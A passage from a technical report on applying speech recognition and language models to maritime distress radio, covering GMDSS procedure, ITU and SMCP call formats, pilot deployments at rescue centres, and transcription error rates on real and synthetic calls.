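# Language models in maritime distress communication: the reliability and assurance needed before operational use

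## How a distress call is handled and what a language model might do

Maritime distress communication is the radio traffic by which a ship in danger calls for help and rescuers organise a response. Since 1999 it has run on the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS), an international set of radio equipment and procedures that connects the ship with rescue authorities ashore and other ships nearby. Much of this communication is still speech over noisy radio. In recent years, researchers and a few companies have begun to add software to the process. Speech recognisers transcribe what a caller says, and language models extract the ship's name and position, classify how serious the call is, or generate calls. Most of this work is still experimental, and many of the experiments use artificial calls.

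According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS) Guide for U.S Flagged Vessels* (2023), passenger ships and cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage or more must carry GMDSS equipment on international voyages. On those ships, the master and every officer in charge of a navigational watch must hold a radio operator's licence. The requirement does not extend to fishing vessels or pleasure yachts, but many of them carry a VHF radio, used for short-range voice communication at sea, and call for help on the same channels. Norway requires a certificate to operate a VHF radio, but the Norwegian Maritime Authority promises assistance to anyone in need in an emergency. A distress call may therefore come from a trained officer or from someone with no radio training.

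### From the alert to the rescue

In an invented case, the *Marsh Harrier*, a small cargo ship with six people on board, is fifteen miles off the coast at two in the morning when water starts entering the engine room faster than the pumps can clear it. The mate presses the distress button on the VHF radio, which sends a digital selective calling (DSC) alert on channel 70. The alert is a short coded burst with no speech. It carries the ship's Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), a nine-digit number programmed into the radio to identify it, and usually the ship's position.

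The position in an alert normally comes directly from the satellite navigation receiver. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's guide, the crew of a ship without this link must enter the position by hand at least every four hours while under way. A ship travelling at twelve knots covers 48 nautical miles in that time, so even a correctly coded alert can give the wrong position.

Receivers on nearby ships and ashore monitor channel 70 continuously and sound an alarm when the alert arrives. The alert gives the ship's identity and position but little about what has happened, so the mate then calls on channel 16, the voice channel for distress. The mate says MAYDAY, then gives the ship's name, its MMSI and its call sign (the letters and digits assigned to its radio station, spoken with phonetic alphabet words such as Alfa, Bravo and Charlie). Next, the mate gives the position, reports the flooding,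 and states the help needed and the number of people on board. International rules fix the wording and order.

A radio message opens with a signal word that shows how serious it is. MAYDAY means grave and imminent danger. PAN PAN marks an urgent problem short of that, such as a grounded ship with nobody hurt. SECURITE introduces a safety warning to others, such as a report of a vessel adrift in a shipping lane.

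A watch officer ashore has been listening. In Sweden the call goes straight to the national rescue coordination centre, which receives alerts and directs search and rescue; callers reach it on channel 16 under the name "Sweden Rescue", according to the Swedish Maritime Administration's *Contact, application and registration*. The officer acknowledges the call, so that the mate knows somebody has heard it, and then asks for whatever was missing or unclear. The mate may have to repeat the position slowly, say how fast the water is rising and confirm whether the crew are in lifejackets. Meanwhile the officer writes up the radio log and looks for the *Marsh Harrier* on the display of the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course. In Ireland the same people staff the coast radio station and coordinate the rescue. *Automatic Speech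 Recognition for Search and Rescue* (2025), a conference paper involving the Irish Coast Guard, gives this double workload as a reason to automate the log.

The centre then decides what to send. France's nine centres coordinate about 15,000 operations a year, according to the French ecology ministry's *60 ans de surveillance et de sauvetage en mer* (2026), and a duty coordinator chooses the boats and aircraft, the tactics and the search area. Volunteer lifeboats take part in nearly half of these operations, and any nearby ship may join in. For the *Marsh Harrier*, that could mean a lifeboat, a helicopter carrying a pump, and a broadcast asking nearby ships to head for the position, all based on a few words from a frightened person over a noisy radio.

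A subcommittee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has agreed a gradual move to digital voice on VHF, but according to DNV's *The IMO sub-committee on navigation, communications, search and rescue (NCSR 13)*, channel 16 will remain analogue and channel 70 will keep its present use. Software that monitors radio for distress calls will therefore have to cope with the same crackle that officers hear now.

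### Why the software can be fluent and wrong

A speech recogniser converts sound into the words that most probably produced it, while a language model works on text. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhancing Safety in Maritime Operations* (2025), a review of possible uses at sea, explains that a language model learns from huge amounts of writing to estimate how likely a word is given the words before it, and writes by adding one likely word after another. Modern recognisers also use which words usually follow others, so when static wipes out half a word, they often output a common word that fits the sentence, whether or not the caller said it. Neither system checks its output against the ship's actual situation.

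*SeaAlert* (Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) describes an experiment on artificial distress calls with simulated radio noise, in which a speech recogniser turned "MV Ocean Voyager" into "Motive Solution Voyager" but transcribed the position in the same message correctly. Manngard's *Maritime Autonomous Systems*, a set of Finnish research slides, includes a plainly broken transcript that reads "this is Mars approach, you've been closed down". The first error is more dangerous because "Motive Solution Voyager" could be a ship's name, while a reader will distrust the second transcript.

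A language model can also produce a detail that nobody said, an error researchers call hallucination. When filling in a form with a space for an MMSI, it may supply nine digits because such spaces usually contain them. Someone reading the clean transcript may not realize that a word was missing, as they would have if they had heard the static.

### Five jobs and what a mistake would cost

The most obvious job for a language model ashore is to transcribe calls and extract the details into set fields. Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu (2026), in *Generating Realistic, Protocol-Compliant Maritime Radio Dialogues using Self-Instruct and Low-Rank Adaptation*, point out that radio conversations often go unlogged while they are happening, so operators have to work from memory. An on-screen transcript would spare them that, but it could contain errors. If the *Marsh Harrier* reports a latitude of 54 degrees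 12 minutes and the transcript has 20 minutes instead, the recorded position is eight nautical miles too far north. An officer who heard the call, or who has the ship on AIS, may well notice the mistake.

A call nobody heard is the harder case. In World Ports' *Sweden uses AI to improve search and rescue operations*, Tobias Nicander, a rescue leader at the Swedish centre, said he wanted transcription because a new call can arrive while the operator is busy with another. A rough transcript of that missed call is much better than none, provided officers do not come to treat an empty screen as proof that the channel was quiet.

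Ranking calls by severity would help the same overloaded officer decide which to answer first. The signal word already provides much of this ranking, but callers under stress leave it out, and a model could in principle recognise a sinking from the description alone. If the model classes the *Marsh Harrier*'s call as routine, six people wait for help while the water rises. Overrating a call's severity does less harm each time, but the harm adds up. The Maritime Executive's *Great Lakes Boaters Risk Prison or Fines Due to Hoax Distress Calls* reports a U.S. Coast Guard warning that false calls make it divert crews and resources. A model that labelled too many calls MAYDAY could have the same effect, and officers would learn to ignore it.

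On board, a model might prompt the seafarer. The IMO publishes about 900 Standard Marine Communication Phrases (SMCP), fixed English wordings meant to be understood despite accents and language barriers. Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu propose software that suggests the right phrase for the situation, and a monitor that warns the speaker if a message departs from procedure before it is sent. In support, they cite European figures showing that human factors were the primary cause of 58.4% of the 26,595 marine incidents that authorities recorded between 2014 and 2023. This is a weak argument for the tool, because human factors include far more than misunderstandings on the radio, and the figure does not show how many accidents better phrasing would have prevented.

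A model that prompts a mate with standard phrases may suggest the wrong one. Manngard's slides describe a method that matches spoken words to the nearest standard phrase, so that "waiting on" a channel becomes "standing by on" it. That change is harmless, but in an unusual emergency the nearest standard phrase may describe a different emergency. If the mate reads it aloud, the watch officer ashore hears a clear human voice using the correct format and has little reason to doubt the message. Reading a screen also takes seconds that the crew of a sinking ship may not have.

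Some researchers want software to answer radio calls for crewless ships, which have nobody on board to do so. *Digitalizing Maritime Radio Communication With AI-Driven Voice Interaction* (Nakilcioglu, 2025) presents a concept that combines speech recognition with speech synthesis. Boote's *How ship drones will soon communicate independently* describes a prototype, built by researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that lets other ships and coast stations ask a crewless ship about its status and intentions in ordinary language. Both are intended for everyday radio traffic, where a bad answer can already contribute to a collision. An error could do more harm on a distress channel, and nobody on board would check the software's words before everyone in range heard them. If the software acknowledged a MAYDAY it had misunderstood, the crew in danger might believe that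 help was coming when it was not.

The remaining job for language models is writing synthetic distress calls for training and testing other software. Developers need these because recordings of real calls are scarce, for operational, regulatory and privacy reasons. Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu built a dedicated generator because general-purpose models tend to write calls that sound right but break the required format. A bad synthetic call endangers nobody immediately, but its faults can pass into every system trained on it, and they are hard to detect in tests that use similar calls. For example, a speech recogniser trained and tested on callers who always speak in complete sentences may score well and then fail on a skipper who is shouting. Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu also warn of false confidence among operators. They leave training speech recognisers on their calls to future work, so it is not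 yet known whether the calls help.

### What rescue services use today

Transcription on shore has advanced furthest. The clearest documented case of such software running on live distress traffic is a full-scale test at the rescue centre in Gothenburg, which Marine Link reported in July 2022. The Swedish Maritime Administration ran the test with the companies Tenfifty and Maranics. Text from the emergency channel reached the centre within a second, with words such as "Mayday", "help" and "sinking" marked so that officers would notice them. The plan was to keep the system in operational use until the autumn and then evaluate it. No evaluation appears to have been published, nor any information on whether the centre kept the system.

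Germany's sea rescue service, DGzRS, led a research project called ARTUS to transcribe VHF calls and locate the sender by radio bearing, so that rescuers could find a ship that was not transmitting on AIS. Its partner Fraunhofer CML, a maritime research centre in Hamburg, prepared training material for the speech recogniser and planned tests in ship-handling simulators. A later paper from the centre, *Adaptation and Optimization of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for the Maritime Domain* (Nakilcioglu, Reimann and John, 2023), describes a multilingual recogniser for VHF. The centre now offers a product, marFM, that transcribes radio traffic and picks out ship names, call signs and positions. Fraunhofer CML's *marFM® and marFM® mobile*, updated in November 2026, describes the product as a supplementary tool for rescue centres and others, but does not name any users.

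An undated Fraunhofer brochure names DGzRS and Fintraffic, which runs vessel traffic services in Finland, as pilot customers. Fintraffic's part began as a research project in April 2023, according to Fraunhofer CML's *Reinventing VHF maritime traffic* (2023), and concerns the centres that monitor coastal shipping. A pilot at DGzRS would be more relevant to distress calls, but the brochure does not say whether any watch officer there has relied on the text during a rescue.

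Evidence of use in France is less clear. Vaiata Dynamics, a start-up that sells transcription for rescue centres, lists the Mediterranean rescue centre at La Garde under "Trusted by" on a preview version of its website. It also advertises a tenfold speed-up in characterising incidents, without explaining how it measured this. *Can AI save lives at sea?* (2025), a BlueTech around the world podcast with one of the founders, describes the tool's development with the French centres and its deployment there. The French government does not seem to have confirmed either publicly. The ministry's June 2026 account of its rescue centres mentions artificial intelligence as a future tool for analysing large volumes of maritime data. One watch officer quoted in it expects AI to assist with the job in the future, but thinks human judgement in an emergency will remain irreplaceable.

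Work elsewhere is at the research stage. The Irish paper evaluates existing recognisers and proposes collecting local recordings to adapt them. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran a one-year project on automatically evaluating marine radio, scheduled to end in December 2025. DLR's *Automatic Speech Recognition for Maritime Situational Awareness* lists unanswered distress calls as a possible result of audio tampering that the system fails to detect.

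Singapore is a useful comparison because its port authority invests heavily in AI. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Spoken Language Understanding of Maritime Radio Communications* (Phuong, Madhathil and Tran, 2025) used Singapore data, but the authority's announced plans are for other uses of AI. Its vessel-traffic prototypes are meant to predict collisions and find congested water, according to Shipping Australia's *Singapore to deploy A.I. to boost navigational safety* (2024). *Opening Address by Mr Ang Wee Keong* (Ang, 2026), in which the authority's chief executive discusses its AI plans, does not mention distress radio.

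Nearly all of these tools are speech recognisers that can also spot names or keywords. None of the public descriptions shows a large language model handling live distress calls. An official US pilot in maritime safety used language models to sort written reports of near misses after the event, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *New SafeMTS Study Highlights AI Innovations to Boost Maritime Safety* (2026). Phrase prompting and spoken replies for crewless ships are still at the research stage. Severity ranking is too, apart from Sweden's marked keywords and the call classification that Vaiata's founder describes. Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu have released their code and data for synthetic generation, so anyone can use it, but it is a tool for developers.

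Commercial suppliers have made little public. VoiceBrain, an American vendor, gave The Waterways Journal a hypothetical example of how its software would handle a mayday on channel 16. It is unclear whether Frequentis, a large supplier of control rooms for rescue centres, or the makers of ship radios offer anything comparable. It is also unclear whether the coastguards of Britain, the United States, Canada, South Korea, Japan or Australia are running unannounced trials.

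## What the rules require a distress call to say and who may send it

The mate of the *Marsh Harrier* follows a format on channel 16 that comes from the Radio Regulations, a treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Article 32 deals with distress. Governments last revised the treaty in Dubai in 2023, and the Dutch government publishes the English text as ITU's *Radioreglement 1979* (2023). Most of the changes took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the library record for ITU's *Radio Regulations* (2024). IMO has also issued circulars for crews, including MSC.1/Circ.1658 of November 2022, which gives guidance on distress alerts. The treaty's distress chapter, by contrast, is binding on every marine station that uses the frequencies and techniques it prescribes.

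### The call and the message

Under Article 32, a spoken MAYDAY consists of a distress call, which identifies the ship, followed by a distress message, which gives the ship's position and the nature of the distress.

For the *Marsh Harrier*, the call consists of MAYDAY three times, the words THIS IS, the ship's name three times, the call sign and the MMSI. The mate then opens the message with a single MAYDAY and gives the name, call sign and MMSI once more. Next, the mate gives the position, the nature of the distress, the kind of help required and any other useful information.

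The treaty uses "shall" for the form of the call, which makes it an obligation, and "should" for the form of the message, which makes it a recommendation. A mate who reports the flooding before the position has therefore broken no binding rule. Software that scores calls for format compliance ought to distinguish between these requirements and recommendations. Otherwise it could deduct the same mark for a call that omits the ship's name as for a message with two items swapped.

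Some items depend on circumstances. The MMSI belongs in the call only if the ship has already sent a DSC alert, so a checker would need the record of channel 70 as well as the audio of channel 16 to determine whether a missing MMSI is a fault. The position should be a latitude and longitude, but a caller who does not know them, or has no time, may describe the position relative to a known place. An extraction form with room only for coordinates would lose a valid position such as "two miles south of the harbour light".

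The treaty's list does not mention the number of people on board. Rescuers want this number, and it fits under "any other useful information", but a checker that fails a message for omitting it applies a stricter standard than the treaty does.

These parts have been stable for a long time. ITU's *Distress and safety communications*, an older edition of the chapter with text from a 2007 conference, lists the same items in the same order. The current edition adds a cross-reference to two general rules on speech. Operators must speak slowly and distinctly "to facilitate transcription", and should use the phonetic alphabet where it applies. ITU's *Resolution 354 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2023), which covers voice distress calls on the older frequency of 2182 kHz, also includes an instruction to speak slowly and distinctly. The drafters presumably expected a radio operator to write the message down, but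 such speech also helps a speech recogniser.

Urgency and safety calls resemble distress calls but include an address, which a MAYDAY call does not. After saying PAN PAN three times, the caller names the station being called, or says ALL STATIONS, three times, and then says THIS IS. The Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, sets out the same pattern for SECURITE. A language model could easily confuse the formats and generate "MAYDAY, MAYDAY, MAYDAY, all stations, this is", which sounds natural but wrongly includes an address.

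Article 30 overrides these requirements by stating that nothing in the Radio Regulations prevents a ship in distress from using any means it has to attract attention, make its position known and get help. A call such as "we're sinking, we're off the point" is therefore allowed even though it leaves out required information. Software ashore may list the missing parts so that the officer can ask for them, but the treaty gives it no basis for discarding a call or lowering its priority because the format is wrong.

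### The American version

*Distress communications* (1986), section 80.314 of Title 47 of the United States Code of Federal Regulations, describes a different call. The caller gives the call sign three times, or the ship's name only if the ship has no call sign. The section does not separate the call from the message and has no step for giving the MMSI. It was last amended in 2008.

| Part | ITU, distress call | ITU, distress message | Code of Federal Regulations |
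|---|---|---|---|
| MAYDAY | Three times | Once | Three times |
| THIS IS | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ship's name | Three times | Once | Three times, but only if there is no call sign |
| Call sign | Once, or other identification | Once, or other identification | Three times |
| MMSI | If a DSC alert came first | If a DSC alert came first | Not listed |
| Position | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nature of distress | No | Yes | Yes |
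| Help required | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other information | No | Yes | Yes, for example the number of people on board |

An American skipper can follow section 80.314 exactly and never say the ship's name, but a checker built on Article 32 would mark that call as seriously defective. The difference also affects transcription, because repetition gives a speech recogniser more chances to catch a word through static. The caller says the name three times in a row and the call sign once under the treaty format, but under the American format says the call sign three times and may never say the name. Test results from one format may not carry over to the other. For a small boat with no call sign, the two openings are nearly the same.

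### Where the standard phrases stand

The treaty fixes the parts of a call but leaves most of the wording open. A note to Article 32 recommends the IMO's standard phrases, the SMCP, for the wording. Under IMO (2002), the resolution containing the phrases, the Radio Regulations take precedence, so anyone who uses the phrases on the radio must comply strictly with ITU procedure. Within that limit, users should keep to the phrases "as closely as possible" in relevant situations.

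The resolution allows users some flexibility over small words such as "the", "a", "is" and "are", which the phrases for emergencies leave out, as seafarers often do. "No danger of explosion" and "There is no danger of explosion" are equally acceptable. This flexibility does not extend to replacing "I am not under command" with "we've lost steering", because the phrases avoid synonyms by design and provide one phrase for each event.

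The rules are stricter about knowing the standard phrases than about using them. To qualify, an officer in charge of a navigational watch on a ship of 500 gross tonnage or more must be able to understand and use them, according to IMO's page on the SMCP. That requirement does not apply to the skipper of a small yacht. Calls also do not always have to be in English. The resolution cites a rule from the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) that makes English the language for safety communication between bridge and shore, unless the people talking share another one. A Swedish fisherman may call Sweden Rescue in Swedish, and a model that can handle only the English phrases would be of little use to the officer who answers.

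The phrases suit software fairly well because each joins a fixed part to a variable one, as in "I require" followed by "pumps" or "tug assistance", so a program can match the first part and extract the second. Answers repeat the question in full. An officer who asks whether a fire is under control should hear "No, fire is not under control". If static removes the "not", the "No" at the start still contradicts the rest. A model that tidies the transcript into a smooth sentence might remove this contradiction, which is the only sign that a word is missing.

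The phrases may be revised. IALA, the international body for marine aids to navigation, hosts an undated working draft that marks changes to the IMO (2002) text. The draft adds a "Read back" phrase for asking the other side to repeat important information, and a note referring readers to the separate ITU table for pronouncing numbers. Read-back would matter for transcription because a second voice would repeat the position, and both the officer and the software could compare the two versions. It is unclear how far the draft has progressed at the IMO, and the 2001 resolution remains the standard to test against.

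### Rules a machine could check

Several SMCP rules are precise enough to program, but nearly all of them have a catch.

Speakers should give numbers as separate digits, so 150 becomes "one-five-zero". Rudder angles are an exception, and a helm order of 15 degrees is "fifteen". A program needs a word-for-word transcript or the audio to check this rule, because many recognisers print "150" whichever way the caller said it. The SMCP has its own pronunciations of the digits, such as "tree" for three, "fife" for five and "niner" for nine, and the 2023 revision of the Radio Regulations added a warning that ITU's figure table has different ones. A recogniser therefore has to accept both sets, along with ordinary English pronunciation.

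Latitude and longitude should be given in degrees and minutes, with decimals of a minute if necessary, and marked north or south and east or west. A program can reject 54 degrees 72 minutes, because minutes must be below 60, and can detect a missing "west". It can also catch confusion between minutes and decimal degrees if its designers have included a check for it. Recording the *Marsh Harrier*'s latitude of 54 degrees 12 minutes as 54.12 degrees, which is 54 degrees 7.2 minutes, would place the vessel almost five nautical miles too far south.

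When a caller gives a position relative to a landmark, the landmark should be a well-defined object on the chart, and the bearing should run from the landmark to the ship, measured on a 360-degree scale from true north. People easily reverse the direction. If a ship is fifteen miles due east of a lighthouse, its bearing from the lighthouse is 090 degrees, but a mate looking at the lighthouse from the bridge sees it at 270. If the mate reports 270 and the software applies the rule literally, it will plot the position thirty miles from the ship, on the far side of the lighthouse and quite possibly on land. A good checker would check whether the plotted point is at sea before flagging problems with the wording.

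Distances should also be given in nautical miles or cables (tenths of a mile), with the unit always stated, and times in 24-hour universal time. A speaker who makes an error says "mistake", then "correction", then the right version, so extraction software has to discard the first figure and keep the second. "Repeat" has a different meaning on the radio than in everyday English. It introduces something the speaker is saying again for safety, while a listener who missed something says "say again".

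The resolution also advises against "may", "might", "should" and "could", because their meaning depends on context. "You may enter the fairway" could be permission or a guess, so the speaker should say "You have permission to enter the fairway", with the label ANSWER in front. A list of banned words would make a poor checker, because the SMCP's own phrases use ambiguous words. One phrase for ending a search includes "may stop search and proceed with voyage", and "can", which is also ambiguous, appears constantly, as in "I cannot control flooding". The rule is about permission, advice and warnings, so a program has to recognise which of these a sentence expresses before applying the rule.

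Developers should also check their copy of the phrases for errors. The Dutch government's online version pairs the spoken helm order "steer one eight zero" with a course of 182 degrees. A programmer who imported that table would copy the error into the software. How well automated format checks perform on generated calls depends on what their designers chose to count.

### What callers leave out

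The SMCP's phrases give some idea of what its drafters expected to go wrong, though they cannot show how often people follow the rules. The rescue phrases include "What is your MMSI number?", "What is your position?" and "What kind of assistance is required?", all of which a complete distress message would already have answered. Other phrases are for reporting that a DSC alert was a mistake or that the position in a MAYDAY was not correct. IMO also notes that misunderstandings over ambiguous words are frequent, especially in communication with vessel traffic services, and have caused accidents.

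Even a certified operator may have little English. The lowest of the four certificates for ships under SOLAS requires an elementary knowledge of one of ITU's working languages, which need not be English. A government may waive that requirement for a ship confined to a limited area. Pleasure sailors and fishermen are subject to national requirements.

A test set of complete, correctly ordered calls would therefore cover only the easy case. A fair one would include calls without a signal word, positions given relative to a headland, numbers corrected partway through, and answers that arrive only after the officer has asked. Only a count from recordings of real distress traffic can establish what share each should have. Until then, the drafters' expectations are a reasonable place to start, although they do not include how often each of these occurs.

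### Who may send a call

Only the person responsible for the ship, normally the master, can authorise a distress alert, a distress call, the messages that follow or an urgency call. The mate of the *Marsh Harrier* may send the alert and speak on the radio, but only on the master's authority. Under Article 46, the master has supreme authority over the ship's radio station and must require every operator to follow the regulations.

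The treaty also requires the station to be controlled by someone with a certificate that the ship's government has issued or recognised. Other people may use the equipment as long as this condition is met. On ships that must carry a radio, the certificate required depends on where the ship sails. A ship that sails beyond the range of VHF coast stations needs someone with the general operator's certificate or one of the two more technical certificates above it. Within that range, the restricted operator's certificate is enough. In a distress case, an adequately qualified person must be available to act as dedicated communications operator. Governments must also ensure that coast station staff are adequately qualified.

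SOLAS determines which ships have to carry radio equipment. India's shipping authority, DG Shipping (2023), reproduces the convention's rewritten radio chapter, chapter IV, which took effect on 1 January 2024. ITU's staffing rules refer to SOLAS, so a ship has to satisfy both.

These provisions are written for a human operator. A certificate must bear its holder's signature and, for sea service, also the holder's photograph and date of birth. Software therefore cannot hold a certificate or act as the operator, but it can be part of the equipment that a certified person controls.

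Whether a master could authorise software in advance is less clear. Article 32 requires the master's authority but does not specify that the master must give it separately for every call. Some alerts are already automatic. An emergency beacon that floats free of a sinking ship transmits without anyone pressing a button, and a DSC radio repeats its alert every few minutes until somebody acknowledges it. These are the best precedents for letting a model raise the alarm, but they are weak. The beacon responds to a physical event and sends a fixed signal, and the radio repeats an alert that a person has already chosen to send. Using a language model to determine from bridge audio that the ship was sinking would give it the judgement that the treaty reserves for the master. If it was wrong, the crew would also have to cancel a false alert.

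### Acknowledging and relaying

A coast station that receives a distress call must pass it to a rescue coordination centre, and the station or the centre must acknowledge it, both as soon as possible. The spoken acknowledgement consists of, in order, MAYDAY, the identity of the ship in distress, THIS IS, the identity of the station answering, RECEIVED, MAYDAY. A program could easily compose this without understanding the call.

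Where coast stations can be reached reliably, a ship that hears a MAYDAY should wait briefly so that a coast station can answer first. If no coast station or other vessel acknowledges a channel 16 call within five minutes, the ship must acknowledge it and relay it to shore by any means available. The crew must also tell their master about the alert as soon as possible.

Digital acknowledgement has stricter conditions. According to a note in ITU's older edition, a DSC acknowledgement stops the automatic repetition of the alert. If software on a passing ship acknowledged the *Marsh Harrier*'s alert by DSC, the alert could stop before a coast station had received it. A ship may therefore acknowledge by DSC on its own initiative only after at least five minutes, when the alert has repeated and the ship has observed neither a DSC acknowledgement from a coast station nor any voice contact with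 the vessel in distress. Software could track those conditions more consistently than a tired officer, but only if its speech recognition was reliable enough not to miss any contact on the voice channel.

A relay begins with MAYDAY RELAY three times, and the ship sending it must make clear that it is not itself in distress. The message that follows must repeat the original information as far as possible. This is difficult for language models, which tend to paraphrase and fill in missing details. If nobody can identify the ship in distress, the treaty allows the relay to call it something like "Unidentified trawler". Software that drafts relays should do the same rather than guess. It should also not offer a DSC relay to all ships on VHF, since a ship that has received a DSC alert from the vessel in distress is not permitted to send one.

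### What this leaves for a model

Transcription and extraction ashore fit the rules most easily. Article 32 does not stop a coast station from displaying text beside the audio, but the duty to forward a call as soon as possible means the call cannot wait for a transcript or for a model to fill in every field. Article 46 obliges everyone who learns anything through the radio service to preserve the secrecy of correspondence, and governments must place operators under the same duty. A rescue service that sends its audio to an outside company, or lets a developer train a model on it, would need to know how its national law applies that duty to a call that everyone in range could hear.

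A model may rank the calls on an officer's screen. Distress communications have absolute priority, followed by urgency and then safety communications. The model may move up a call that describes a sinking but lacks the word MAYDAY. Moving a MAYDAY down because the description sounds mild would override the priority that the treaty gives the call.

On board, a phrase prompter is acceptable as long as the master has authorised the call and a certified operator controls the radio. Its templates must follow the ITU format, with the SMCP phrases placed inside it. The warning monitor that Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu propose could alert the mate to a missing position, but it must not block the call until the mate supplies one, because a ship in distress may use any means it has.

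Software that speaks for a crewless ship faces the most obstacles. The treaty does not require the responsible person to be on board, so an operator ashore might be able to give the authority. The rules on certificates are harder to meet because they are written for the personnel of stations on board ships. Even a system meant only for routine conversation would need to recognise distress traffic. On receiving a distress call, every station must immediately stop any transmission that could interfere with it. Stations not involved must then stay silent on the frequencies in use until they hear that normal working may resume. The controlling station enforces this silence with SEELONCE MAYDAY and ends it with SEELONCE FEENEE, both pronounced as French. A voice system that missed these signals and kept asking another ship about its intentions would break the rules and could interfere with the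 distress traffic.

Synthetic distress calls raise a question of authority only when someone transmits them. Stations should avoid testing on the distress and safety calling frequencies, and should identify any unavoidable test there as a test. A developer who wants real radio noise on a synthetic MAYDAY should record it through an artificial antenna, which absorbs the signal, or on a frequency that nobody monitors for distress calls.

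## Turning marine radio speech into text

Most of the jobs a language model could do ashore start from a transcript. If the speech recogniser wrongly transcribes a ship's name as "March Carrier", software that fills in the name will probably copy the mistake, which will remain until somebody replays the recording.

### Why marine radio is hard to transcribe

Marine VHF carries sound only up to roughly 3 kHz, about the same as an old telephone line. Much of the difference between "f" and "s" lies above that, which is one reason seafarers say Foxtrot and Sierra. Fraunhofer CML's *Innovation for maritime radio communication* reports that quality also varies with distance, antenna height and weather, and that engine noise and the accents of multinational crews make messages harder to follow. Someone calling from a liferaft on a handheld radio, with the antenna a metre above the water, faces nearly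 all of these problems.

The radio also loses words outright. A caller who starts speaking before the transmit button is fully down cuts off the first syllable, which in a distress call is the start of MAYDAY. When two ships transmit at once, a marine receiver tends to reproduce the stronger signal and suppress the weaker one. A nearby yacht asking about a berth could therefore blot out a distant MAYDAY, leaving only the yacht's call in the transcript. Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, explain that aviation uses amplitude modulation partly because it suffers less from this effect, although it picks up more noise.

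Names and letters are hard to transcribe even on a clear channel. A ship can have almost any name in any language, and speech recognisers are biased towards words that were common in their training data. The phonetic alphabet avoids confusion between letters, but some of its code words are also ordinary words or names, so a recogniser may treat "Mike" and "Victor" in a call sign as people's names.

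### Counting the errors

Researchers usually report a word error rate. They compare the transcript with what the caller said, add up the wrong words (substitutions, S), missing words (deletions, D) and added words (insertions, I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the mate says "Mayday, this is Marsh Harrier, six persons on board", which is nine words. The recogniser prints "Mayday, this is March Harrier, persons on board, over". The transcript has one wrong word ("March"), one missing word ("six") and one added word ("over"), so the word error rate is 3/9, or 33%.

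Word error rate counts every word equally. Suppose a caller says "Mayday, this is Marsh Harrier, six persons on board." The transcript "Mayday, Marsh Harrier, six persons board" has an error rate of 33% but keeps everything a rescuer needs. The transcript "Mayday, this is Marsh Harrier, sixty persons on board" has an error rate of only 11%, but could lead rescuers to send the wrong number of boats.

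Scoring choices also make papers hard to compare. Wee and colleagues divide the total errors in their test by the total words, while other researchers may average the error rates of individual messages. If a nine-word call has three errors and a 91-word call has none, the first method gives an error rate of 3% and the second gives nearly 17%. Researchers must also decide whether "one five zero" and "150" match. The human transcript used for scoring may itself be wrong. Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, collected about 62,000 police transmissions, averaging under three seconds, and found them challenging for people as well as machines to transcribe.

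### SeaAlert's artificial calls

For SeaAlert, Atia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, write 1,872 radio messages, split equally among distress, urgency, safety and routine. Each request specified the severity, one of three styles (formal, informal or third-party), one of 12 kinds of incident, and whether to include a signal word. The model returned each message with details such as the ship's name and position in separate fields, so the researchers had an answer key without having to transcribe recordings. They discarded replies that failed basic checks.

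Speech synthesis software then read the messages in 109 voices. The researchers used noise profiles derived from real marine VHF recordings to add noise at two signal-to-noise ratios: 12 decibels, where the speech is about 16 times as powerful as the noise, and 6 decibels, where it is about four times as powerful. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, transcribed the noisy speech with an average word error rate of 29.6% at 12 decibels and 36.2% at 6.

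The noise became four times as strong relative to the speech, yet the error rate rose by less than seven percentage points, so some of the errors may have little to do with the radio. An error rate for the clean synthetic speech would help to settle this, but Atia and colleagues do not report one. The way the voices read numbers may have caused some of the errors. In a sample transcript, the MMSI 123456789 appears as "123,456,789", which suggests that the voice may have read it as a number in the millions rather than as nine separate digits, as a seafarer would.

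At the higher noise level, transcription lost 27.1% of the signal words, which contributed to later mistakes in judging severity. In one sample, PAN PAN became "PAM PAM", which a watch officer would recognise at once but a program searching for the exact words would miss. In the same transcript, "no injuries reported" became "no injuries supported" and a slight swell became "slight snow".

The sample messages in the paper also show the unrealistic details a language model produces when nobody checks its output. All four ships have "Ocean" in their names. Both messages that give an MMSI use 123456789, which cannot belong to a ship because ship MMSIs begin with a digit from 2 to 7. The three positions given as coordinates are all on land: one in the western suburbs of Tokyo, one in Los Angeles and one a few streets from the beach in San Francisco. The positions make no difference to Whisper,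 because it transcribes speech without checking locations. The names and MMSIs might make transcription easier, since familiar words and consecutive digits are easier to guess than a name like *Marsh Harrier* or a real MMSI. The dataset is public, so anyone could count how common these patterns are.

A real caller may have to talk over an alarm or stop to give an order, whereas Atia and colleagues set their synthetic voices for clarity. They call the voices diverse but do not describe the accents. They acknowledge that the results may depend on the voices, the noise and how the signal breaks up over time, and they suggest further tests with parts of the audio missing. SeaAlert is useful for comparing methods under identical conditions, but its error rates are a poor predictor of performance at a rescue centre.

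### Results on recorded voices

Fraunhofer CML has tested its speech recogniser, marFM, on real radio traffic. Nakilcioglu and colleagues describe a system that cleans the audio before recognising the speech, and a Fraunhofer CML research poster, *marFM®, A Multilingual Automatic Speech Recognizer (ASR) for VHF-Radio Communication*, shows a further stage that corrects the text. The developers trained marFM on 56 hours of English and German VHF recordings and tested it on six hours, alongside Whisper and two versions of an older recogniser adapted for German.

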